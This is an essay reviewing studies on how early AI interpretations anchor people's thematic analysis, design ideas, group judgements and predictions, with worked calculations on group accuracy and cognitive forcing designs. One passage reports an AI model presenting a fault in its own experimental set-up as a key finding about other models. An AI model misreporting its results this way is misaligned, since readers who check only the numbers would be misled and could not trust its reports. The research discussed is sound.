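Studies in which researchers use AI for their own analysis often describe the researchers as staying in charge. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), researchers working on Ghanaian education modified, deleted and rejected the AI's codes, and added codes and comments of their own. They repeatedly corrected codes that were too literal and replaced neutral wording with language that reflected the strain of the job. The study used interaction logs and revision records, which provide direct evidence of these edits.

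This is good evidence that these researchers didn't accept the AI's codes without checking. But the study didn't compare them with researchers who worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI's codes shifted their reading. A researcher can, like Ines, reject much of a list and still end up closer to it than if she had never seen it.

*DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) tested a tool that helps researchers generate codes and themes and revise them in rounds. Eighteen qualitative researchers used it on Reddit posts. The tool's output aligned strongly with their refined versions, and they reported a lower workload. Sharma and colleagues present the alignment as a success, and it may be one, but Choi and colleagues treat high agreement between experts and AI as a warning. High agreement can support either conclusion if nobody knows what the researchers would have written without the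 tool. Choi and colleagues could draw theirs only because they also had experts label the transcripts without AI.

The direction of any shift depends on what AI codes tend to be like. Evaluators in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a paper on software engineering research, found many codes clear and relevant, but described others as too broad, mostly descriptive and lacking depth, and said that some missed subjective or expressive content. If that is typical, anchoring on an AI's codes would make many separate analyses more general, even if no single code was wrong.

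### Copying features from an example

Designers call getting stuck on an early idea "design fixation." Researchers measure it by counting how many features of an example appear in people's own designs, which works even though designs, like themes, don't lie on a scale. In classic experiments by Jansson and Smith, people who saw an example produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs were more like the example.

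In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a robot with 14 notable features. A third worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could generate images with Midjourney.

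The statistical model's estimates imply that a typical sketch shared about 24 per cent of the example's features when people had no help, 33 per cent when they could search for images and 35 per cent when they could generate them. Both kinds of help fairly clearly increased the overlap, but the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the experiment gives little reason to blame AI in particular. People with Midjourney also produced somewhat fewer sketches, of fewer kinds. The drop in number seems to have come from the time they spent generating images, because it disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent sketching.

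In this experiment, participants stuck to an early idea that came from the researchers, not the AI. Midjourney's images seem to have reinforced it. Two-thirds of the prompts mentioned robots or used words from the instructions, and 44 per cent of the images showed humanlike robots similar to the researchers' example. The more of the example's features the latest images contained, the more the next sketch tended to contain (a correlation of 0.56). But participants wrote the prompts themselves, so someone already thinking of robots would both ask for robots and draw them. The correlation doesn't show how much the images influenced the sketches.

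A few participants moved away from the robot but then fixated on the AI's images. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then drew two more that closely resembled what Midjourney was showing. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. It is the part of the study closest to anchoring on an AI's interpretation, but the evidence is individual cases. The researchers measured fixation by counting features of the robot, so these sketches scored fairly low.

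Later results are mixed. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) concludes that generative AI helps most in the early phase, when designers try to come up with many ideas. In the later phase, when they develop an idea, AI made designs more novel and elaborate. A design can be both novel and fixated, however. A designer with a dull first idea may produce something more novel by copying an AI's image closely, and ten designers who do this may all produce similar designs.

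### Ideas before or after the AI

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, varied when the AI became available, which none of the studies of topics and labels did. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as "urine makes a jellyfish sting worse". Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

People who used the AI from the start produced fewer ideas, and those ideas were much more similar to the AI's (0.90 compared with 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same wording). They also felt less ownership of the result and were less confident in their own creativity. There was no clear difference in how varied each person's ideas were, so starting with the AI seems to have affected whose ideas people submitted more than the range of those ideas.

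Part of that shift follows from the design. Someone who writes three ideas before seeing the AI's can't have copied those three, so if she keeps them, her list will be less similar to the AI's no matter what she adds. Comparing only the ideas people added after the AI became available, or asking everyone for a new list a day later, would test influence better. The measure also counts shared words, so someone who rephrased an AI's idea would seem more original than she was.

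Qin and colleagues' task also differs somewhat from interpretation. They told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, whereas someone interpreting transcripts has evidence that can contradict her reading. The trainee teachers in Yan's study did have evidence, but they chose from ready-made readings.

### Athletes who already know how the run felt

Some people reject an AI's interpretation, sometimes enthusiastically. In October 2024, the fitness app Strava began showing a short AI-written account of users' workouts below figures such as distance and pace. Users hadn't asked for it and saw it whenever they opened the activity. In *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?*, Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues (2026) analysed 297 Reddit threads, with 5,692 comments, from about the first six months after the launch.

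Most of these users thought the AI's accounts matched their experience poorly. One runner was told that the day's pace was down and replied that this was "because I ran up a hill". Mountain bikers were told that rides over rough ground were slower than their weekly average, and someone recovering from shoulder surgery was congratulated on a fast pace. Users objected less to errors in the numbers than to the AI's interpretations, such as treating a deliberately slow session as a poor one.

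Users saw the account before they had reviewed their figures, but they already had an opinion because they had done the workout and knew about the hill, the headwind and the sore knee. In that respect they were like people who judge first, and their resistance fits the experiments in which doing so protected people from bad advice. The nursing researchers had no such knowledge when the AI listed its themes, because none of them had left the hospital or read a transcript.

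Novices and people whose friends seldom commented on their activities were more likely to welcome the AI's remarks, while experienced athletes tended to find them patronising. One user liked the four-week evaluation because it revealed things they wouldn't otherwise notice, which makes sense because a trend over four weeks is hard to feel physically. This suggests that people may be most open to an AI's interpretation when they have the least to check it against.

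Shalawadi and colleagues didn't measure whether the AI's reading shifted users' interpretations or narrowed their range. Their study shows that many users didn't accept the AI's reading uncritically, but people who post about a feature are probably more annoyed by it, or more pleased with it, than people who don't. Users also wouldn't complain about an influence they hadn't noticed. For example, a runner who glanced at "slower than usual", felt a little worse about the run and closed the app would have had no reason to write about it on Reddit.

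### AI summaries in group analysis

Intelligence analysts who work in shifts have to take over analyses that others have begun. The incoming analyst inherits an interpretation, and possibly its mistakes, before reading much of the material. *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, describes a research project on whether a chatbot would reduce or worsen problems at these handovers, including inaccuracy blindness.

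Paletz, Kane and colleagues (2024) built a test for this in *Developing HATIT*. Participants took over an investigation in a fictional world, with 59 documents totalling hundreds of pages. Some had an AI called Illuminate, which summarised documents in a conversational style and grouped social media posts by topic, and others had no AI. The experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, so participants had less experience with such tools than most people have now.

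Participants with the AI had a more accurate transactive memory system (a team's shared sense of who knows what). They also felt more frustrated and more pressed for time. Neither result shows whether their conclusions moved towards the summaries. A team could remember better who had read which document and still share a mistaken view of what the documents meant.

The same researchers followed this in 2025 with *Virtual Collaborative Analysis*, an experiment on the effects of two AI summarisers. *Post-Public AI* (2025), the editorial for the same journal issue, describes the experiment as a study of how types of AI shape trust and attention. Both matter for early interpretations, because a summary directs people to some documents and away from others. But people can trust a summary, or attend to it, without adopting its interpretation. To measure whether analysts adopted it, researchers would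 need to compare their conclusions with the summary's and with those of analysts who never saw it.

AI summaries can also improve analysis. Nitzl, Cyran and Krstanovic (2025) tested a military intelligence tool that searched and summarised texts and picked out names. Under time pressure, people who used its AI features produced better assessments than a control group, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources. The experiment compared participants' answers with those of experts, not with the AI's. The researchers also warn that such tools have limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory, which is when an early interpretation can mislead people most.

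The largest experiment with teams also measured quality. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. That result doesn't show how closely the proposals followed the AI's suggestions, and good proposals could still repeat the same few ideas.

### Groups that talk before or after seeing the AI

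In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested whether a group should talk before it sees the AI's answer, which is close to the question Cheng and Houben raise. Groups of four master's students worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that gave prepared answers and explanations. It got 13 puzzles right and 6 wrong, and all its errors came after the ninth puzzle, by which time the students had reason to trust it.

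For each puzzle, every student first answered privately. Group-first teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute, gave a joint answer, saw the AI's answer, and had another minute to settle on a final answer. AI-first teams saw the AI's answer before their two-minute discussion.

| | Group-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles right before discussion or AI | 50% | 58% |
| Puzzles right at the end | 75% | 79% |
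| Improvement | 25 points | 21 points |

The AI-first teams finished slightly ahead, by less than one puzzle per team, but they had also started ahead. The group-first teams improved more. With so few teams, neither difference means much. (The paper reports six teams, though its averages fit seven, with four of them group-first.)

The group-first teams had a total of 38 wrong answers when the researchers combined the students' private answers by vote, 32 after discussion, and about 19 after seeing the AI's answer and talking again. Errors therefore fell more after the AI's answer arrived than after the opening discussion, even though the paper's abstract calls deliberation with peers the most powerful booster of performance. The last minute included both the AI's answer and more discussion, and either could have helped.

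Group-first teams were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. This may not mean that the AI influenced them less, because Natali and colleagues used different baselines for the two groups. They measured the group-first teams' change from their answer after discussion, but the AI-first teams' change from an average of their private answers, so the AI-first teams' changes include the effect of talking to one another. Group-first teams also had half as long to consider the AI's answer, which could explain some of their reluctance to use it.

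The AI-first teams also differed from the nursing researchers in that each student had already answered privately, so the AI's answer could influence the discussion but not anyone's first opinion. Earlier experiments on groups suggest this matters a good deal, because anchors and colleagues' preferences did harm mainly by affecting each member's own judgment, and less through the discussion. The difference between the two kinds of team was small here, but it could be much larger when nobody has formed an opinion beforehand.

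### How teams decide whether an AI's output is good

When there is no right answer, a team has to judge for itself whether an AI's reading is any good. Hussain and Sveen (2026), in *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, found that teams did this by experimenting repeatedly with the AI, relying on rough cues, judging whether the output was plausible, and refining it in hindsight. They describe evaluation as a negotiation among team members. The study doesn't measure whether teams' interpretations shifted or narrowed, or how often teams skipped evaluation.

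Still, plausibility is a weak test of an interpretation the team has already seen. In Epley and Gilovich's account, people stay too close to an anchor because they stop adjusting once an answer seems plausible. "Workload" is a plausible reason for a nurse to leave almost any hospital. Three researchers could agree that all five themes sound right, and truthfully report that they evaluated the AI's output together, without learning anything about these twenty nurses.

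Imperfect output may sometimes be better for discussion. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) describes earlier research on public spaces in which flawed AI-generated images got people talking. It also describes workshops in which design students' ideas converged as they shared their interpretations of generated images. Convergence is often the purpose of a workshop, so it's a problem only if the group would have preferred an idea it never considered. The paper adds that researchers have paid less attention to how such images affect a group over repeated rounds of discussion and generation, although sensemaking normally happens in repeated rounds.

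### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the point at which a group making sense of open-ended material sees an AI's interpretation, though several come close.

| Study | When people saw the AI's output | Who worked together | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | While reading, or never | Pairs, after working alone | Interviews |
| Schroeder and colleagues | While reading, or never | Nobody | Conversations, with labels supplied |
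| Qin and colleagues | From the start, or after their own ideas | Nobody | Arguments for a claim |
| Natali and colleagues | Before or after discussion | Groups of four | Logic puzzles |
| Paletz and colleagues | During the analysis, or never | Analysts at a shift handover | 59 documents |

In *Effects of Collaboration on the Performance of Interactive Theme Discovery Systems*, Chen, Das and colleagues study people who look for themes together using AI-assisted tools. They compare working at the same time with working at different times, but do not vary when the AI's themes arrive. Reeve's murder-mystery experiment varied the timing of a misleading lead within a group, but the lead came from the researchers and the mystery had a solution.

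In the experiment, teams of three would analyse the same transcripts. Some would see an AI's themes before reading, some after reading but before talking, some after agreeing on their own themes, and some never. In each condition where teams saw AI themes, half would see one good list and half would see a different good list, so that movement towards a list couldn't simply reflect what the transcripts said. Raters who didn't know which team had seen what would then judge how much each team's account resembled each list. They could also compare the teams' accounts with one another. A record of which transcripts team members opened would show how much they had checked.

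Such a study would need many participants, though, because each team produces only one account, whatever its size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two of the four conditions, the researchers would need about 17 teams in each condition, or roughly 200 people in total, all willing to read hours of interviews. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 teams in each condition, or nearly 800 people.

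## When is following an early AI interpretation a mistake?

Whether following an AI's early interpretation is a mistake depends on how good the AI is compared with its users, and on whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In a group, it also depends on how many people follow the same answer. Following the AI can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, just as it can be sensible to trust a good weather forecast that turns out to be wrong. Evidence that people move towards an AI's interpretation therefore doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

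### Predicting which students will pass

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats excessive reliance on AI predictions as a form of anchoring bias. In the paper's first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as the parents' education, absences and past failures. An AI's prediction appeared alongside the facts.

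The workers first practised on 15 students, and learned the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. Rastogi and colleagues told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure, but its real accuracy on new students was 66.5 per cent. In the test, which covered 36 students, the researchers also flipped eight of the AI's correct predictions, so the predictions that workers saw were right only 58 per cent of the time.

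The flipped cases were meant to reveal anchoring, because workers who had learned the task had some reason to disagree with the AI. They disagreed in 48 per cent of these cases when they had 10 seconds per student and 67 per cent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from the AI's answer, as the resource-rational model predicts. The evidence is fairly weak, because the confidence interval for the effect of each extra second, estimated at 1 percentage point, runs from 0.1 to 1.8.

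In their second experiment, 479 workers saw all ten facts, while the AI used only seven. People working alone were right 61.9 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. People with the AI were right between 61 and 61.9 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers allotted the workers' time, so the AI made almost no difference overall.

But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people who saw the prediction were right only 36 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for people working alone. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this difference to anchoring bias.

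### Misled or biased?

The behavioural economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, thinks “anchoring bias” is the wrong label for what the workers did. They had heard that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and their practice confirmed it. In his view, they were right to rely on it and made mistakes because the researchers had misled them.

Suppose a worker who is right 62 per cent of the time disagrees with the AI, and that the two make their errors independently. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, it will be right in 78 per cent of their disagreements, so she should usually give way. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, it will be right in 48 per cent of them, so she would do about as well by keeping her own answer. A worker who believed the researchers' figure of 85 per cent would therefore have given way too often, even though her reasoning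 was sound.

Rastogi and colleagues do have a definition of anchoring bias that allows for sensible reliance. In their model, a person combines the AI's prediction with the other evidence, and anchoring means giving the prediction more weight than it deserves. With only two possible answers, this comes to:

odds that the AI is right = odds from the other evidence × (AI's accuracy ÷ AI's error rate)^*β*

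A *β* of 1 is the correct weight, and anything higher is anchoring. An AI that is right 85 per cent of the time should multiply the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time should multiply them by 1.5. Because 1.5 raised to the power of 4.3 is also 5.7, someone who wrongly believes that a 60 per cent AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and weights it correctly given that belief, behaves exactly like someone who knows the true figure and has a *β* of 4.3. The experiments can't distinguish between the two, because nobody told the workers the true figure.

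Collins also points out that disagreement is a poor measure of adjustment. One worker might start from the AI's answer and gradually move away from it, while another might accept the answer unless she notices a strong reason not to. Both would disagree with the AI more often if they had more time, but only the first is adjusting. Pass-or-fail predictions can't reveal the difference because they have no intermediate values.

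Finally, the AI helped people when it was right, which Collins notes could equally be described as a benefit of anchoring. The figures from the second experiment imply that, in those cases, people working alone were right about 70 per cent of the time, while people with the AI and a constant time limit were right roughly 80 to 87 per cent of the time. This bias looks a lot like ordinary trust, since it helps this much when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong.

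### Do people rely on AI too little?

Collins thinks the more common error is moving too far from good advice. His reanalysis of a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey supports this. In the experiment, people could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts and then alter them. People who could change ten of the forecasts made them less accurate on average, while those who could move each forecast by up to ten points ended up about as accurate as the model. Rader and colleagues' finding that people push away from good advice also fits this pattern.

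For broader evidence, Collins cites a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI performance. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, in which AI agents search for new studies and extract the results. The table compares the two. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that people with AI did worse.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
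|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both, AI usually helped people, but people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), the 2024 analysis found that the combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but did better than either alone when people were better than the AI. The analysis also found losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had always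 copied the AI.

This supports Collins, with some caveats. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include the AI's performance alone. Comparing the combination with "whichever did better" also makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, because the better score in any one experiment is partly luck. And results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to a particular task, such as finding themes in interviews.

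A shortfall also doesn't show that people should have relied on the AI more in every case. Suppose an AI decides whether each of 100 passages is about workload, and gets 73 right. Marek changes 20 of its answers. If 15 of those 20 were wrong, he ends up with 83 right. If only 5 were wrong, he ends up with 63. He follows the AI equally often in both cases, so whether he does better or worse than the AI depends on which answers he changes.

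### Mistakes that good advice can still cause

Collins is right about the first experiment, and his objection weakens the second. But people can make mistakes with an AI that is good on average and they have good reason to trust.

One mistake is failing to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Collins observes that, in the second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. If that were always so, people could only choose how much to rely on the AI overall. But judging before seeing the AI's advice made Yan's trainee teachers more accurate when the advice was misleading and made little difference when it was sound. The trainees who saw the advice first could evidently have recognised more of the bad advice, since similar people did so with the same information, so some of their reliance was a mistake.

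Rastogi and colleagues also found a hint of this. They told one group whether the AI's confidence in each prediction was high or low, and gave it more time when the confidence was low. Overall, this group was no less accurate than the other groups with AI. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the group was right 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for the other groups with AI. But it still did much worse in these cases than people who had never seen the AI's prediction, even though it knew that the AI's confidence was low.

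Collins would probably accept this, because he says the real challenge is recognising when an anchor is informative and deciding how far to adjust. His objection doesn't address influence that people don't notice. Suppose Ines has no idea whether workload was the nurses' main reason for leaving, so the odds are 1 to 1. An AI says it was, and it is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, which should raise the odds to 4 to 1. She then reads the transcripts and agrees. If her reading is independent and she is right 75 per cent of the time, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. But if she agrees only because the AI's list shaped what she noticed, her reading adds no evidence and the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

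This is the illusion of confirmation, and it is an error however good the AI is. Ines's conclusion may well be right, but she is too sure of it, and she may stop reading too soon. The workers who predicted students' results may not have made this error. They knew they were using the AI's predictions, and the experiments didn't record what they thought beforehand.

### Good for each member, bad for the group

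Advice that makes every member of a group more accurate can make the group less accurate. For example, suppose five people and an AI each estimate the same quantity. Their estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. Each person then revises their estimate by giving the AI's estimate the same weight, *w*, and the group averages the five revised estimates.

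member's typical error = √[(1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 10²]

group's typical error = √[(1 − *w*)² × 10² ÷ 5 + *w*² × 10²]

Averaging divides the first term by five because the members' own errors partly cancel out. The AI's error is the same in all five answers, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

| Weight on the AI | Each member's error | Group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| One sixth | 8.5 | 4.1 |
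| One third | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| One half | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A member working alone does best to give the AI's estimate half the weight, since it is as good as their own. But if all five members do this, the group's error rises from 4.5 without the AI to 5.5 with it. The best weight for the group is one sixth, because the AI is one of six equally good sources. If members give it more than one third, the group does worse than it would have without the AI.

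*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* states that a simple average gives too much weight to information that people share. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) applies this principle to shared decision aids, which can make people's answers more accurate but also more alike. The group benefits only if its members' average squared error falls by more than the spread of their answers around the group's average. Here, when members give the AI half the weight, their average squared error falls from 100 to 50, but the spread falls from 80 to 20, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 20 to 30.

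The same thing can happen when people interpret evidence to answer a yes-or-no question instead of estimating a number. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well if individuals do better than chance and their errors aren't highly correlated. Suppose five detectives each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a witness is lying. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If they all follow an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, each detective becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84 to 80 per cent.

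Under some conditions, the group in the first calculation would gain from members giving the AI the weight that is best for each of them:

- The AI is much more accurate than the members. With five members who typically miss by 10, the AI's error has to be below about 5.8.
- The group is small. Two people gain from an AI that is as accurate as they are, and three break even.
- The members already make similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is above about 0.17, averaging removes less of the error and an independent AI has more to offer.

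The last condition may be common, since colleagues often share training and assumptions. If the correlation is 0.5, giving an equally accurate AI half the weight reduces the group's error from 7.7 to 6.3. Even then, the best weight for each member is higher than the best weight for the group. A biased AI would increase the group's error.

This complicates Collins's argument that people rely on AI too little. Someone who gives a weight of 0.2 to an AI as accurate as they are is making a mistake as an individual, but that weight is close to the best one for a group of five. Experiments on individuals can't detect this group benefit. People wouldn't discover it through ordinary incentives either, because each person does better by relying on the AI more. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, proposes rewarding forecasters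 for the accuracy of the crowd's average instead of their own, which gives them a reason to adjust for information that the others have also seen.

### Choosing from an AI's shortlist

An AI may also present several possible interpretations and leave the choice to the user. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analysed this mathematically. In their model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows a person its top few. The person then picks one, and succeeds if it is the best of the full set. Both make errors, and rankings become less likely as more pairs of options are in the wrong order:

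probability of a ranking ∝ *e*^(−accuracy × number of pairs in the wrong order)

Donahue and colleagues compare an unanchored person, who ranks the options independently of the algorithm, with a fully anchored person, who treats the algorithm's ranking as the true order and then makes their own random errors around it.

If a person is unanchored and as accurate as the algorithm, having them choose between the algorithm's top two options provably beats either working alone. If the person is fully anchored, the pair provably does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is, for any shortlist that has at least two options but omits some.

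Suppose there are three suspects, and the detective and the AI both have an accuracy of 1 in the formula, so each would put the culprit first about 67 per cent of the time. If the AI shows the detective its top two suspects, an unanchored detective picks the culprit 69 per cent of the time, compared with only 55 per cent for a fully anchored one.

The reason is that a fully anchored person adds errors but no information. If she picks the AI's second choice, she does so without any knowledge of her own about that suspect, so she is more likely to be abandoning the right answer than correcting a wrong one. Ruth, who accepts the AI's first choice, would do better, since she would match its 67 per cent. The theorem shows that asking people to choose adds nothing useful once they have lost their independent view. It is not a general argument against following an AI.

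Real people are rarely anchored so completely. In simulations with five options, Donahue and colleagues found that a partly anchored person could still improve on the algorithm if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With three options, they found that a person can do better by working with a moderately less accurate algorithm, but that adding a person to an algorithm improves accuracy only if the person is almost as accurate. Similarly, in the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when people outperformed the AI.

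The model assumes that one option is best and that the person can't choose anything outside the shortlist. Someone who has the transcripts can add a theme the AI missed, but only if they notice it. If the AI's list keeps them from looking further, they are in much the same position as the person in the model.

### How good are AI interpretations now?

Whether following an early AI interpretation is a mistake depends largely on how accurate the AI is, and experiments with older models probably understate how accurate AI is now. In Choi and colleagues' study, GPT-4's list of topics omitted five of the 20 that the experts settled on. Current models are far more capable, but they still seem weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with clear instructions.

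In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of tests, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. Models could suggest promising research directions, but had more trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

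An AI model can misread its own evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this fault in the set-up as a key finding about what the models could do. The count of failures was accurate, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found no error and might then have looked for reasons why the models were so weak.

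In that round, models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic to get a point across, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. If this holds for interviews too, users have better grounds to trust an AI's answer to "Which nurses mention pay?" than its answer to "Why did the nurses leave?", which is the kind of question an early list of themes answers.

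An AI can fall short of Epoch's standard and still do better than the person using it, since Epoch's employees are specialists in their own work. A new manager with an hour to understand twenty interviews might do much worse than the AI, and would usually be right to start from its account. But the people who gain most from following an AI are often the least able to tell when they shouldn't, and she would struggle to spot a mistaken explanation.

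### When no answer is correct

When the right choice depends on what people want, they can't decide whether to follow an AI by its accuracy alone. Cheng and Houben give travel planning as one example. Suppose four friends have a week in Portugal, and an AI proposes six cities before any of them has said what they would like. They drop one city and book the other five. The plan may be efficient and well reviewed, but it is a poor plan for them if three of them would have preferred to spend most of the week at the beach.

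In the calculation with five members, the AI's estimate deserved some weight because it contained information about the true answer. An AI has no such information about whether the friends prefer beaches to cities, unless they have told it or it can guess from what similar travellers like. It may have good information about train times and prices, and the friends should rely on it for those. But following its taste would move them away from their own preferences without making their choice more accurate, so the ideal weight on its taste is close to zero.

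But people don't always have a settled preference for the AI to displace. Someone who has never been to Portugal may discover what she wants by reacting to an early plan. If any pleasant week would do, accepting the first plan saves her an evening of searching. Neither seems like a mistake. A better sign of a mistake is that she would have chosen differently after seeing some alternatives, or after learning that a hotel chain had paid for its place in the plan. The same applies to the friends, who might discover that none of them had wanted the six cities and that each had assumed the others did.

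Interpreting interviews involves questions of fact and questions of judgement. In a study of nurses, whether anyone mentioned poor equipment is a question of fact, and an AI that reads every transcript may answer it better than a tired researcher. Whether to organise the findings around workload or distrust of managers depends partly on the evidence and partly on the study's purpose. A hospital planning its budget might want the first, and a union investigating how managers treat staff might want the second. An AI's accuracy about the facts doesn't show that its themes suit the study's purpose, so it isn't a sufficient reason for researchers to adopt them.

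## Which designs protect the user's own interpretation, and what do they cost?

The best-supported way to protect a user's own interpretation is to have them record it before they see the AI's, but this works badly when time is short. Showing evidence for several possible answers has also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, while explaining a single answer mostly hasn't. Most of the tests used questions with right answers, which let researchers count how often people accepted the AI's mistakes. It's harder to tell whether a design has protected an interpretation worth keeping when people are identifying themes, because there are no right answers to check against.

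### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they decide, so that they have to think about the problem themselves. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time.

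Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. All three designs give people a chance to form a view before the suggestion can anchor them, but only the first ensures that they do.

| How often people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
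|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The middle row is an estimate from the other two.)

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to bad suggestions. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the suggestions were good, so overall accuracy hardly changed. These figures pool the three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

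Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy on the whole task rose from 2 to 11 per cent with forcing, while other people's rose only from 3 to 6 per cent. But both groups gained about equally on the ingredient choice alone.

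Later results are mixed. Judging first helped Yan's trainee teachers resist misleading advice. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, describes a 373-participant experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, and they helped least among participants who enjoy hard thinking less.

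### Delaying the AI

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested delayed chatbot access on an open-ended task. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer. The company had polluted the water supply and would deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some could question a chatbot that had all the documents, either for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout.

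Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each document cited and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented content, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to wait for the AI did worst. They worked alone for nearly seven minutes, and 38 per cent reported that they couldn't then make good use of the chatbot. With 30 minutes, those who started alone scored about a point higher than those who started with the AI, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, early access impaired performance when people had enough time, but it's safer to conclude that people who started with the AI gained less from extra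 time. Twenty more minutes added 3.9 points for the late group and 0.7 for the early group.

Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot hadn't given the writer. With more time, the late group wrote 1.8 more of these on average, and the early group 0.3 more. The chatbot had given both groups similar numbers of arguments, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that starting with the AI limited the arguments people thought of later, even though the early group worked without it for the last 20 minutes.

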